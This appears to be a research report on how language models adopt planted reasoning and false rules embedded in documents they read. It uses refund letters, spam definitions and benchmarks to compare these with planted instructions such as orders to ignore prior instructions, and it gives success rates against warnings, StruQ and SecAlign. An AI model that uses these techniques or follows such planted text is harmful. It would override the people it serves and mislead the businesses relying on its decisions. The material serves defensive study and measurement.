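# Language models adopting pre-written reasoning planted in the documents they read

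## What does it mean for a model to adopt reasoning it has read?

Planted reasoning is an argument that someone puts into a document to lead a language model that reads it to a chosen conclusion. Language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, now read a lot of text written by strangers, such as web pages, emails, customers' letters and code comments. People give a model this text because they want it to affect the answer. But sometimes a document contains a complete argument for a wrong conclusion, and the model continues from there as if it had done the reasoning itself.

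This report covers text that a model reads while doing a task for someone. People can also tamper with the text used to train a model, but that changes the model for everyone who uses it afterwards, while a letter in one customer's file ordinarily affects only how the model handles that file.

### One stream of text

A language model takes in text and produces more text, one word or piece of a word at a time. Everything it needs to know about the task has to be in the input, including the company's instructions, the user's question, any documents and the model's own work so far. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes this input as a single continuous stream divided by role tags, which mark whether a stretch of text comes from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself.

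Illendula, Livingston and colleagues (2026), in *I Think, Therefore I Attack*, give an example in which a user asks for 123 times 456. The text begins with a system instruction to be brief and to use Python for mathematics. Next come the user's question, the model's reasoning inside tags (the user wants a product, and Python can calculate it), the call to Python, the result of 56,088 and the answer. The model receives all of this as one long string with markers in it, where a person would see contributions from several parties.

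The application sets these markers. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, the application always supplies a message's role, and developers may send messages under the "assistant" role that the assistant never wrote. A tag therefore records what the developer declared about a piece of text, and the model has no independent way to check who wrote it.

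Tags are also coarse. A shop's assistant might receive a customer's letter and a delivery company's records through the same kind of tool, with the same tag on both. Provenance tagging can be much finer. It marks each piece of text with its source so that the model or the surrounding software can treat it accordingly.

### The model's own reasoning

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Wang and colleagues showed that a few worked examples in the input were enough to make large models write out such steps, and that the models then answered arithmetic and common-sense questions better. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) credits Nye and colleagues with an earlier method of intermediate computations called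 "scratchpads".

A reasoning model writes a long trace before answering, without needing examples, because its developer has trained it to. Ye and colleagues, citing Guo and colleagues (2025), say that these models have a separate role for their own reasoning. They explain that the tag around a reasoning trace marks the model's own thinking, which it should "trust" and act on, while the tag around a tool's output marks outside content, which it should use without obeying any instructions in it.

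For this to work, the trace has to go back into the input. OpenAI's *Harmony Response Format* (2025), a guide to the tags its gpt-oss models use, tells developers to send the reasoning back with the tool's output when the model pauses to use a tool, and generally to drop it once the model has given its final answer. In the guide's example, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The model notes that it needs the weather function and calls it, and on the next pass it receives both its own note and the weather report.

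When a model reads a stranger's text, its own unfinished reasoning is often nearby in the same stream. Only the tags and the writing style distinguish the two, and anyone who writes a document controls its style.

### How strangers' text gets in

One route is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers a question using documents fetched from a collection. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, presented it as a way to combine what a model has stored in its parameters with an outside collection of text. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) breaks the usual system into three steps. Software turns the question into a list of numbers, uses those numbers to find relevant documents, and gives the documents to the model along with the question. No person has to look at the documents before the model receives them.

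Another route is through agents, which are models that use tools such as a browser, a mail account or a command line, and read the result of each action before choosing the next. *ReAct* (2022) described an early design in which a model combined written reasoning with actions such as looking something up on Wikipedia. An agent that draws a wrong conclusion from something it has read may act on it, for example by making a payment or deleting a file.

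Attackers can use both routes. Indirect prompt injection is an attack delivered through content that a model reads while working rather than through the user's message. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for*, arguing that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions. They found that text on a web page could steer the chat assistant in Microsoft's Edge browser even when human visitors could not see the text. The attack is usually a planted instruction, a command hidden in a document, but planted reasoning can arrive the same way.

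Under OpenAI's *Model Spec*, attached files, quoted text and tool outputs have no authority by default, and the model must treat any instructions in them as information. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganised version on October 29, 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found that the ranking of authority was fundamentally unchanged and that the list of main risks now includes manipulation by third parties. The rule is clear enough for commands but helps less with arguments, because an argument is already information and the model still has to decide whether to believe it.

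### A refund request

Take an online shop that refunds purchases within thirty days of delivery and leaves the decisions to an assistant built on a language model. A customer asks for a refund on April 20. The delivery company's record, which the assistant can open, shows that the parcel arrived on March 3, forty-eight days earlier. The right decision is to refuse. The customer has attached a letter, however, and the assistant reads it. The letter might contain any of these:

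(a) A command. One line, addressed to whatever software handles the case, orders it to approve the refund.

(b) The customer writes an argument: the parcel arrived on April 2, April 20 is eighteen days later, and the shop allows thirty days, so a refund is due.

(c) A passage partway down the page looks like a finished check, written in the terse first person of a reasoning trace. According to the passage, the delivery date and the shop's rule have been looked up, the request passes, and only the payment remains.

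Letter (a) contains a planted instruction. The assistant goes wrong only if it is mistaken about who may give it orders. It does not have to believe anything false about the parcel, and it could pay out while knowing that the thirty days were over.

Letter (b) contains a planted argument, meaning planted reasoning that reads as the document's own case for a conclusion. The arithmetic and the account of the shop's rule are correct, and only the date is false. Even if the assistant knows exactly who wrote the letter and that the writer wants money, it can still go wrong, as a tired human clerk could, by accepting the date without opening the delivery record.

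Letter (c) is imitated thinking, which is planted reasoning written to sound like the model's own deliberation. Here the assistant has to mistakenly believe that a check was already done, which leaves it little reason to open the record. The most extreme form of this error is role confusion, in which the model internally represents text as coming from a different source than its role tag indicates. Approval alone would not prove role confusion, since the assistant might also have believed the passage because it took it for a note by a colleague in the shop.

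(b) and (c) differ in whose reasoning it appears to be. The customer could turn the letter's planted argument into imitated thinking by rewriting the false date and the count of eighteen days in the assistant's manner, leaving every step unchanged. Attackers also combine the forms. In one experiment by Ye and colleagues, a web page contained a fake user command together with forged reasoning for obeying it. When such a page succeeds, it is hard to tell whether the command or the reasoning was responsible unless the same test also includes the command alone, as theirs did.

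### Adoption, quotation and mention

A model adopts planted reasoning when it reaches the planted conclusion because of that reasoning and would not have reached it otherwise. Suppose the assistant approves the refund after reading letter (b). If it would have approved the refund anyway, perhaps because it is lenient with every customer, it did not adopt the letter's reasoning. Nor did it if it opened the delivery record, found that the parcel really had arrived on April 2, and based its decision on the record. If it approves the refund after reading letter (a), it has obeyed a command, since that letter contains no reasoning to adopt.

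A weaker letter might make only a bare claim that a refund is due, without the supporting steps. If the assistant approves the refund just as readily on the bare claim, it is relying on the customer's word, and the argument about dates has added nothing. A model adopts reasoning only if the steps affect its decision.

A model can quote a document's reasoning without adopting it. An assistant that tells a manager "the customer writes that the parcel arrived on April 2" is attributing the statement to the customer. It may even set out the customer's whole argument in its reasoning trace, compare it with the delivery record and refuse the request. A search of the assistant's output would then find many phrases from the customer's letter, even though the assistant hadn't adopted its reasoning.

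The assistant can also do the reverse, telling the customer that the request falls within the thirty days without mentioning the letter, although the letter is its only reason for thinking so. Illendula and colleagues cite earlier work which found that text inside reasoning traces shapes the final answer and that models "rarely disclose this influence". Disclosure here means telling the user that a document contained suspicious text or influenced the answer. It is separate from adoption, since an assistant might report an odd passage in the letter and still pay the refund, or refuse the refund without mentioning the passage.

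Security researchers mostly report the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model gives the attacker's answer or takes the attacker's action. If the model gives a refund in twenty of fifty runs with letter (c), the rate is 40%. This rate includes every refund, whatever its cause, so it is evidence of adoption only when compared with other figures, such as the number of refunds in fifty runs with no letter, or with a bare claim.

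### When adoption is a fault

The definition of planted reasoning covers good reasoning as well as bad. Suppose the delivery company made an error, the parcel came on April 2, and the customer encloses a dated delivery slip. The letter could then be word for word the same as letter (b), and the assistant should follow its argument and pay. The shop asks for supporting documents so that they can change decisions, and an assistant that no letter could persuade would be useless for the job. Similarly, when a user asks a coding assistant to build a feature, OpenAI expects it to follow the project's README files and relevant code comments, because the user has implicitly given those texts some authority.

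Adopting reasoning is a fault, then, when the reasoning is false or when its author has no standing to decide the matter. The reasoning in letter (b), as first described, is false. An example of the second fault would be accepting the argument of a customer who admits that forty-eight days have passed, explains that a hospital stay took up most of them, and says a decent shop would make an exception. All of this may be true, and the argument may be good, but the shop decides whether to grant exceptions. Unless the shop has given the assistant that power, the assistant should at most pass the argument to someone who has it.

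Standing can also apply to only part of a text. The *Model Spec* has an example close to the refund case. A developer shows a customer service assistant a customer's written preferences and tells it to follow them only on style. The preferences include a thank-you line at the end of each reply and any shipping discount the customer asks for. In the reply that OpenAI marks as correct, the assistant refuses free shipping and ends with the thank-you line.

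In the same document, OpenAI warns that a model should not let content of lower authority influence how it interprets principles of higher authority, and lists logical arguments as one way someone might try to do this. The refund assistant can apply this by considering the customer's evidence about the parcel while leaving the meaning of the refund rule to the shop. Some disputes are harder to divide this way. If the delivery company left the parcel at a depot on March 3 and the customer collected it on April 2, the customer and the shop may agree on both events but disagree about which was the delivery.

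## How does planted reasoning differ from a planted instruction?

The refund assistant's goal is to apply the shop's thirty-day rule to each request. A customer who wants money can try to override that goal or interfere with how the assistant pursues it. Letter (a), the one-line order to approve the refund, tries to override the goal, and an assistant that obeys it has stopped applying the rule. Letter (b) gives a false delivery date, which leads the assistant to the wrong answer even though it still applies the rule.

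The customer could also misstate the rule. Suppose the letter gives the true delivery date of March 3 but claims that, under the shop's policy, the thirty days begin when the customer opens the parcel, which was on April 2. The assistant then has the right goal and the right facts, but it pays out because it applies a rule the shop never made.

Most published injection attacks change the model's goal, so many defences look for instructions in text that should only contain information, or for actions the user never requested. These defences may miss a false rule about refunds, because a customer can state it as a fact and paying refunds is part of the assistant's job. Classifiers that look for injected commands can also miss persuasive emails, which may not contain any commands.

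### False rules for spotting spam

*Reasoning Hijacking* (Liu, Tang and Tung, ACL 2026) tested false rules on three sorting jobs. It defines reasoning hijacking by three conditions: the user's task instruction is unchanged, nothing in the planted text directly orders a particular answer or a different task, and the model's answer differs from the one it gives without the planted text. The third condition concerns only the outcome, so a model that changed its answer for an unrelated reason would still meet it. Meeting the definition therefore doesn't show that the model adopted the planted reasoning.

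The tasks were to spot spam among 1,000 emails, toxic remarks among 1,000 comments and negative opinions among 2,000 film reviews. Half the items in each set were spam, toxic or negative, respectively. The five models (Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral-3.2-24B, Gemma-3-27B and gpt-oss-20b) took turns as attacker and target. All are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. The attack success rate covers only items that the target had classified correctly before the attack.

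In one published case, an application uses Gemma to check whether an email is spam. The email advertises a design service to improve a company's visual identity. When the attacker adds a faked earlier answer and an order to reply that the email is not spam, Gemma detects the order, cites the email's vague promises and pushy language, and answers that it is spam.

In the other version, the attacker adds a definition that counts an email as spam only if it has both a generic greeting and unsolicited contact details, such as a phone number. Gemma checks for each feature in turn. It finds that the opening isn't personalised but is not strictly a generic greeting like "Dear Customer" either, and it finds no contact details. It therefore answers that the email is not spam.

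That conclusion follows from the definition, but Gemma's mistake was to accept a definition of spam from the email it was supposed to be judging. The definition is plausible because both features are common in spam, but plenty of spam lacks one or both. The attacker picked features that this email didn't have and presented them as requirements.

In the toxic comment case, Gemma describes the comment as "highly offensive" but still classifies it as non-toxic because the insult does not fit the planted definition.

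### Orders and false rules under the same defences

Liu and colleagues compared their attack with six attacks that plant instructions. The simpler ones tell the model to ignore its instructions and print a given answer. The most elaborate, Topic Attack, leads up to the planted instruction through a made-up conversation. These figures are for Gemma, first without a defence and then with a warning in the prompt that malicious users may have tampered with the text.

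| Planted text | Toxic comments | Negative reviews | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to ignore instructions | 98.7% → 4.7% | 94.9% → 1.8% | 100% → 21.8% |
| Faked answer plus order | 100% → 25.6% | 100% → 1.6% | 100% → 67.8% |
| Topic Attack | 100% → 99.9% | 99.9% → 45.6% | 93.5% → 73.1% |
| False rules with reasoning | 93.7% → 94.2% | 93.9% → 94.4% | 96.1% → 96.1% |
| False rules alone | 54.8% → 55.3% | 58.2% → 55.3% | 45.5% → 33.7% |

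Without a defence, these orders worked about as well as the false rules with reasoning, or slightly better. The warning stopped many of the orders but had no effect on the false rules with reasoning. This makes sense because the warning told Gemma to focus on the email, and following the false rules didn't appear to conflict with that.

The pattern has exceptions. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, Topic Attack succeeded every time on all three jobs against each of three prompt defences, although it needed about twice as much text as the false rules. Liu and colleagues also tested StruQ and SecAlign, two methods that train a model to follow instructions only from the trusted part of its input. Under StruQ, false rules with reasoning changed between 47% and 59% of answers, more than any of the orders did. Under SecAlign, the false rules with reasoning did much better than orders on film reviews (22.8%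 against at most 3.7%), about the same as the best order on toxic comments, and worse than Topic Attack on spam (55.3% against 84.8%).

To check that Gemma kept its original goal, Liu and colleagues added small duties to the spam job, such as answering in a fixed format or opening with a greeting. Under the false rules, Gemma carried out three of the four duties 98% of the time. It carried out the fourth, reporting what it could find out about the sender, 76% of the time, compared with 69% with no attack. When the planted text gave orders instead, Gemma carried out no duty more than 49% of the time. Part of that gap arises because an order to print one particular sentence leaves no room for a greeting. The high figures under false rules are more informative, since they show that Gemma was still doing its assigned job while getting the answers wrong.

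False rules alone changed roughly half of Gemma's answers, and adding a worked check of the item against those rules raised that to more than nine in ten. When the attacker kept the worked check but chose rules at random, without making sure that the item failed them, success fell to 70.7% on toxic comments and 75.5% on reviews, but only to 89.9% on spam. Choosing rules that the item failed therefore made the attack more effective, but it usually succeeded even with random rules.

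The spam figures need a further correction because meaningless filler text alone changed about 30% of Gemma's answers on spam. One likely reason is that gibberish makes an ordinary email look like spam. Qwen3-30B listed nonsensical text among the signs of spam when it was preparing the attack. The 45.5% for false rules alone is only modestly higher than the filler's 30%, while the 96.1% for the full version is still far higher.

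The study provides less evidence about stronger models or tasks without a fixed set of answers. Across the fifteen pairings of model and task, attacks tended to succeed more often where accuracy without an attack was higher (r = 0.616). Liu and colleagues suggest that models solve easy classification tasks with shortcuts, and that a planted rule replaces one shortcut with another. If so, a task that requires the model to examine evidence closely might be harder to subvert this way, but their experiments do not include one.

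### Orders that stay close to the task

Tests of planted instructions often use orders unrelated to the user's request. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a document that contains an order to advertise a product. If models refuse such orders but accept planted arguments, they might be refusing because the orders are out of place rather than because they are orders.

In October 2026, Gong, Wang and colleagues separated these possibilities in *On Task, Off Track* with a benchmark called NTBench. Every attack in it is an instruction, but the attacks differ in the result the attacker wants. In one example, a user asks for a workshop announcement based on planning notes that give a 10 a.m. start. A model that obeys a planted instruction to print "HACKED" abandons the request, while one that obeys an instruction to announce the workshop for 11 a.m. produces something that still looks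 like a good answer.

For each task in the benchmark, a model took a correct answer and proposed variants that kept most of it. The model was asked for errors in one track and for harm in another, such as adding an organiser's private phone number to an announcement. A judging model or a set of rules then removed variants that were still acceptable. Three experts audited a sample of 600 and confirmed that 91.3% of the sampled errors in language tasks and 98.0% of those in agent tasks were real.

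Seven models each received three orders per task, on ten collections of language tasks and two agent benchmarks. An attack counted as successful only if the model did not make the same mistake without it. The table shows the share of language tasks on which at least one of the three orders worked.

| Model | Unrelated orders | Orders for an error | Orders for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 3.2% | 36.7% | 18.4% |
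| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4% | 33.0% | 13.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4% | 19.2% | 4.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.9% | 35.7% | 12.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5% | 51.3% | 32.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.1% | 36.2% | 14.5% |

Meta-SecAlign's developers trained it specifically to resist injection, but it still made the requested error on more than a third of the tasks. On the agent benchmark AgentDojo, instructions to make an error also worked more often than unrelated instructions, in 7.5% to 32.4% of cases compared with 1.5% to 5.9%. Gong and colleagues also found that, by Meta-SecAlign's own probabilities, the requested wrong answers were much closer to the correct answer than the unrelated ones were, so an attack had less to change.

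The comparison between related and unrelated orders isn't perfectly even. The attacker could see the user's request and a correct answer when writing the related orders, but drew the unrelated ones from a fixed pool. In the agent tests, Gong and colleagues also discarded related orders that another model, Qwen3.8-27B, failed to carry out even when told to, and they used different tests of success for the two groups. Even so, the gap on language tasks is large, and for orders to make an error, it appeared in all seventy combinations of model and task collection.

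These results make it harder to argue that planted reasoning explains every attack that gets past a defence against unrelated orders, because a plain order can also get past if it asks for something close enough to the real answer. They don't undermine the spam study, though. Liu and colleagues used orders and false rules that were meant to produce the same wrong label, so the difference between the two under a warning wasn't due to how far the result was from the task.

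### Nine dimensions and a missing one

*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a taxonomy that sorts prompt injections along nine dimensions with two options each. Six concern how the attack arrives and lasts: whether the system trusts the source, whether the attack comes in one piece or several, whether the user can see it, whether a person could read it without decoding, whether it takes effect only under some condition, and whether it is meant to change the assistant's memory or settings. The other three compare the attack with the user's task: whether it is on the same topic, whether it changes which actions the assistant takes or only their content, and whether the attacker intends the original task to be completed correctly.

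The last three are the useful ones for classifying planted reasoning. The false definition of spam is on topic and changes only the content of an answer the model would have given anyway. It also disrupts the task, because Chang and colleagues count a falsified answer as disruption. The refund letters differ slightly because approving a refund may add a payment the assistant would not otherwise have made.

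Chang and colleagues used the taxonomy to look for gaps in nine benchmarks and found that 19 of the 144 pairings of options from different dimensions appeared in none of them. They also rewrote forty AgentDojo cases so that each attack was on topic, affected only content and depended on a condition. None of the original attacks worked on GPT-5.6 Luna, but 17.5% of the rewritten ones did. This is consistent with Gong and colleagues' finding, but three properties changed at once, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them.

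A plain order to answer that the email is not spam is, like the false definition, on topic, changes only content and disrupts the task. If the attacker puts each in the same place in the same email, they also match on the taxonomy's other six dimensions. The taxonomy then doesn't distinguish the two attacks, although Gemma responded to them very differently once it had a warning.

This happens because the labels always classify an "injected instruction". Under the rules for automated labelling, the judging model has to find the attacker's main objective and separate it from supporting deception, such as cover stories and fabricated confirmations. Planted reasoning is mostly supporting deception, so the judge sets it aside before choosing most of the labels. One rule does cover planted text that makes up the result of a check the user asked for, which counts as disrupting the task. Letter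 (c), with its finished check of the delivery date, would fall under that rule, but the resulting label records what happens to the task, not how the text persuades the model.

Chang and colleagues do not present the list as complete. They would accept a new dimension if it is distinct from the others and changes which defences work. Whether an attack uses a command or an argument seems to meet both conditions, at least on the evidence from Gemma and StruQ.

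*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by defining injection without mentioning instructions. Planted text is an attack when it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make. By this test, a customer's false statement of the shop's refund rule is an attack even if it is phrased as helpful information. If the source does have authority over the matter, a false statement is misinformation, which the paper treats as a separate problem. This definition helps with letters about rules. How it applies to letter (b) is less clear, because the customer is a natural source on when the parcel came, unless the shop has said that the delivery company's record settles it.

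### Can the distinction survive mixed cases?

A good objection to this distinction is that it may be of little use, because real attacks mix the two forms so thoroughly. Planted reasoning often ends in a command, since an attacker who has convinced the model of something usually wants it to act. Planted instructions often come with reasons. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) includes an email that tells the agent to click a button and suggests that other people have done so. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 concluded on its own that the button must be there to reveal the email's content, and treated clicking it as part of the task.

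Liu and colleagues' own attack combines a planted argument with imitated thinking. The full version contains a block marked as an instruction, which asks for step-by-step reasoning and states the false rules. A first-person passage follows, inside tags like those around a reasoning trace. The attack also states which label the email should get. It satisfies the condition against direct commands only on a narrow reading.

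Grammar alone doesn't distinguish planted reasoning from a planted instruction. "Only emails with a generic greeting are spam" is a statement, and "treat only emails with a generic greeting as spam" is an order, but a model that accepts either will make the same mistakes. Zhang and colleagues make this point about their own categories, which they define by the belief an attack targets, not by whether the sentence is imperative.

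Real attacks may mix planted reasoning with planted instructions, but experiments can separate their effects. Researchers can keep the attacker's intended result the same, and where possible the request itself, and change only whether the text is written as reasoning or as an instruction. If the attack's success rate changes, the form matters.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in ninety cases. In one, a buyer disputes a damaged item, and the user has told the agent to take the refund amount from the platform's order record, which authorises $899.99. The buyer's evidence is written to raise the refund to $1,074.99 in six ways, each aimed at a different part of the decision. The figures are averages over five models, first without a defence and then with one that tries to detect and remove injected text.

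| What the planted text gets wrong | Example from the refund case | No defence | With removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | An order to refund $1,074.99 | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| The rule | Policy adds a $175 repair cost | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| The consequences | A lower refund will trigger a chargeback | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| The options | The system can't process a lower amount | 19.0% | 3.9% |
| The meaning of a record | The $899.99 leaves out a repair allowance | 12.4% | 9.5% |
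| The current facts | The authorised total is $1,074.99 | 18.6% | 12.1% |

A false rule worked more often than an order, but false consequences and false readings of a record worked less often, so arguments were not consistently more effective than orders. The difference was clearer with the defence, which removed most of the threat from orders but much less from false facts and false readings, because these look like ordinary content. A combined attack that gave several of these reasons had the highest success rate in both conditions, at 21.8% and 14.0%. It is also the closest to a planted argument, because several of the single statements are bare claims.

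Other experiments keep the request the same. Ye and colleagues found that a fake user command to leak a file worked on most models in 0% to 2% of attempts. With forged reasoning added, it worked in 56% to 70%. Illendula and colleagues found that malicious tasks never worked on agents when written as a plain request, but the same tasks worked up to half the time when written in a model's own thinking style.

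Changing an attack's form can also weaken it. In *Decision Hijacking*, Wu and Lim (2026) tested Jev, a model that picks an action from a list and writes no text. Across 510 cases, Jev chose the attacker's action nine times when the planted text was a plain request. It never did so when the same request followed a command to ignore previous instructions. These are very small numbers from one unusual model, but since only the added command differed, it probably explains the drop.

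A full test of planted reasoning would need four versions of the same document: the instruction alone, the reasoning alone, both, and neither. Ye and colleagues' agent test includes the instruction alone and both together, so it doesn't show whether forged reasoning would work without an instruction. Liu and colleagues come closer to testing the reasoning alone with a version of their spam attack that drops the tags and the stated conclusion. It still changed 92.3% of Gemma's answers. But it kept the first-person voice, a request to reason step by step and an appeal to "system settings", so some of its success may be due to those features rather than the argument.

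## How can adoption be measured?

When the refund assistant wrongly approves a request, the cause may be the letter's argument, its conclusion, its style or the assistant's own miscounting. To tell these apart, a researcher has to run the same request with different letters and compare how often each leads to a refund.

### Attack success rate

The attack success rate, successes divided by attempts, depends on what the researcher counts as an attempt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which participants made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for judging and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate is 3.2% if every attempt counts, as in the paper's published rates, and 12.8% if only submissions count.

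Someone or something also has to decide what counts as a success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat the measured rate as an estimate of a true rate and show how a judge's errors distort it:

measured rate = (true rate × share of real successes the judge catches) + ((1 − true rate) × share of failures the judge counts as successes)

In one example, attacks on two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. But it makes different kinds of error on each, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This is less of a problem with refunds, because a program can check whether the money was sent.

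With retrieval-augmented generation, the planted document first has to be fetched. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AdversarialCoT*, therefore split the rate in two:

attack success rate = chance that the document is fetched × chance that it misleads the model once fetched

In one test of 100 questions, the search software fetched the planted document for 91, and the document misled the model on 78% of those, so the overall rate was 71%. Only the 78% figure measures adoption, because a low overall rate could mean either that the model resisted the planted reasoning or that it never saw it.

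### Which documents to compare

Five other versions of the letter help to separate the possible causes.

| Version | In the refund case | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral document | A letter of similar length about the parcel, with no case for a refund | The model's own mistakes and the effect of extra text |
| Bare claim | The letter says only that a refund is due | The effect of stating the conclusion |
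| Same argument, another style | The false date and the count of eighteen days, in a customer's ordinary prose | The effect of sounding like the model's own thinking |
| Same style, absurd logic | A finished "check" that passes the request because the box was blue | Whether the steps need to make sense |
| Same request as a command | An order to approve the refund | The effect of giving reasons instead of an order |

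Researchers have to choose the neutral document carefully, because irrelevant text can also change answers. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked fourteen models whether a proposed answer to a question about an image was right. Attaching an explanation from a different question made the models reject correct answers 30.7 percentage points more often, while generic filler had only a small effect.

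Comparing planted reasoning with a bare claim matters because the claim alone can have a surprisingly strong effect. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) added one sentence to each of 8,627 medical questions, either a made-up clinical finding that supported a wrong answer or a plain assertion that the wrong answer was correct. All three models chose the wrong answer more often after the assertion than after the finding, by 10 to 27 points. Without that comparison, the made-up finding would have seemed highly persuasive.

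Cai and colleagues got a different result because they added an explanation to the proposed answer instead of replacing the answer with an explanation. The models rejected 42.4% of wrong answers on average when shown the answer alone, and 29.7% when it came with an ordinary justification. This design is closer to planted reasoning, which usually includes both a conclusion and the steps towards it.

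But the justifications also reduced the rejection of correct answers, from 23.3% to 12.6%. To separate general leniency from a loss of judgement, Cai and colleagues used two measures from signal detection theory, where z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve:

- ability to tell right from wrong: d′ = z(rejection rate for wrong answers) − z(rejection rate for correct answers)
- strictness: c = ½ [z(rejection rate for wrong answers) + z(rejection rate for correct answers)]

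Strictness fell by 0.39, while the ability to tell right from wrong showed no clear change on average. A test with only false arguments would not have shown this. A test of the refund assistant would therefore also need to include some customers whose parcels really did arrive on April 2.

The versions should also name the same source. In the medical study, GPT-5.4 was 71 points more likely to choose the wrong answer when the assertion came from an authority, but only 4 points more likely when it came from a patient. If the bare claim is attributed to a customer and the planted reasoning to a delivery company, the results will mix the effect of the source with the effect of the reasoning.

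To test the effect of style, Ye and colleagues rewrote forged reasoning so that it no longer sounded like the target model, and also tried absurd reasons in the original style. One rewrite may not be enough, because the effect of style can depend on the task. *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?* (2025) compared six styles of misinformation and found that formal text misled models more when they had to match facts, while narrative text misled them more when they had to reason.

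### Only counting items the model gets right

Suppose the assistant handles 250 requests with no planted text, gets 50 wrong, and on 30 of those approves a refund it should have refused. If the researcher then adds a planted letter to all 250 and counts the refunds, those 30 will look like successes for the attacker. To avoid this, researchers usually keep only the 200 requests that the assistant got right without the letter. Wu and Lim likewise measure success only on cases that qualify before the attack.

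A model may fail a question it previously answered correctly, so a neutral document is still needed after filtering for questions the model answers correctly. *Jev-ToM* (2026) retested the decision model Jev on questions it had previously answered correctly, and accuracy on the fresh run was 96.4%. Adding supporting reasons raised accuracy to 99.0%, while swapping the reasons attached to a right and a wrong answer lowered it to 25.3%.

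Filtering also removes the questions a model is least sure about, where its answers may be easiest to influence. It usually leaves different questions for different models, which makes their rates harder to compare. Linzmayer and Elhadad kept every question and took the rate at which the model chose the wrong answer with the added sentence, then subtracted the rate without it.

### A worked example

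A researcher can take 200 items that a model gets right without any planted text, run each one with three documents, and count how often the attacker's target answer appears.

| Document | Target answers | Rate | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 6 | 3% | |
| Bare claim | 50 | 25% | 22 points |
| Planted reasoning | 110 | 55% | 30 points |

The attack success rate is 55%, but only 30 percentage points of that come from the planted reasoning. Stating the conclusion adds another 22, and the model gives the target answer 3% of the time without either.

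The 30 points are a net figure. For example, the model might have given the target answer on 70 items only with the reasoning and on 10 only with the bare claim, a difference of 60 items. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analyzing such differences question by question, which usually gives a more precise estimate than treating the two rates as unrelated. In this example, the 95% confidence interval for the reasoning's effect would be about 22 to 38 points.

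The researcher could then test the effect of style by rewriting the same argument in ordinary prose. If this version produced 80 target answers, or 40%, changing the style would have removed half of the 30 points. If absurd logic in the original style produced 100 target answers, or 50%, the quality of the argument would hardly matter in that style. The effects of style and logic don't have to add up to 30 points, because a good argument may work better in one style than another.

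### How many runs are enough?

An attack that fails in all 50 runs may still work occasionally. If its true success rate were 7%, it would fail 50 times in a row about 3% of the time, so the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 0% to about 7%. For 25 successes in 50 runs, the interval is roughly 36% to 64%.

Illendula and colleagues used fifty runs per condition, enough to show that the gap between their plain requests (0%) and their most effective imitated thinking (50%) wasn't luck. Their results also include a difference between 8% and 10%, which means very little at this sample size.

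These intervals assume independent runs, but repeated runs of one document are not independent evidence about documents in general. If a researcher tests two letters 25 times each, and the model always adopts the reasoning in one and never in the other, the result is 25 in 50, but only two letters have been tested. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, cites earlier work showing that error estimates can more than triple once they account for repeated sampling of the same item.

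### What answers, traces and actions can show

Comparing a model's final answers across documents shows how often the planted reasoning changed its conclusion, but a single answer doesn't reveal what caused it. Running the same item many times with and without the planted text gives better evidence of the cause. Linzmayer and Elhadad ran each item ten times per condition when choosing cases for closer study, and kept only those in which the added sentence raised the rate of the wrong answer by more than 20 percentage points.

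A reasoning trace can show that the model considered the planted text, but it is weaker evidence that the text changed the answer, since a model can quote an argument without adopting it or adopt one without quoting it. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched for words related to a hint in 10,506 cases where models gave the wrong answer the hint suggested. The words appeared only in the trace in 55.4% of cases, in both the trace and the answer in 32.4%, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%.

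To measure how a trace affects the answer, Linzmayer and Elhadad took forty traces in which a small model had reached the planted wrong answer without mentioning the added sentence. They cut each trace at several points, attached the first part to the original question without that sentence, and let the model finish thirty times. Any rise in the wrong answer could only come from the partial trace. When the added sentence was a made-up finding, the wrong answer typically reached 50% of completions about a third of the way through the trace. When it was a bare assertion, this happened about 70% of the way through. Some of that delay may be normal, since the study had no matching traces from unmanipulated questions for comparison.

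Actions are often easier to score. In the competition, programs checked most scenarios for the harmful tool call. But a harmful call, such as a payment, doesn't show whether the agent believed an argument or obeyed an order. Nor does a failed attack show that the agent resisted. Illendula and colleagues required the agent to finish the malicious task, so if an agent accepted the planted reasoning and then made a technical mistake, it would count as a failed attack.

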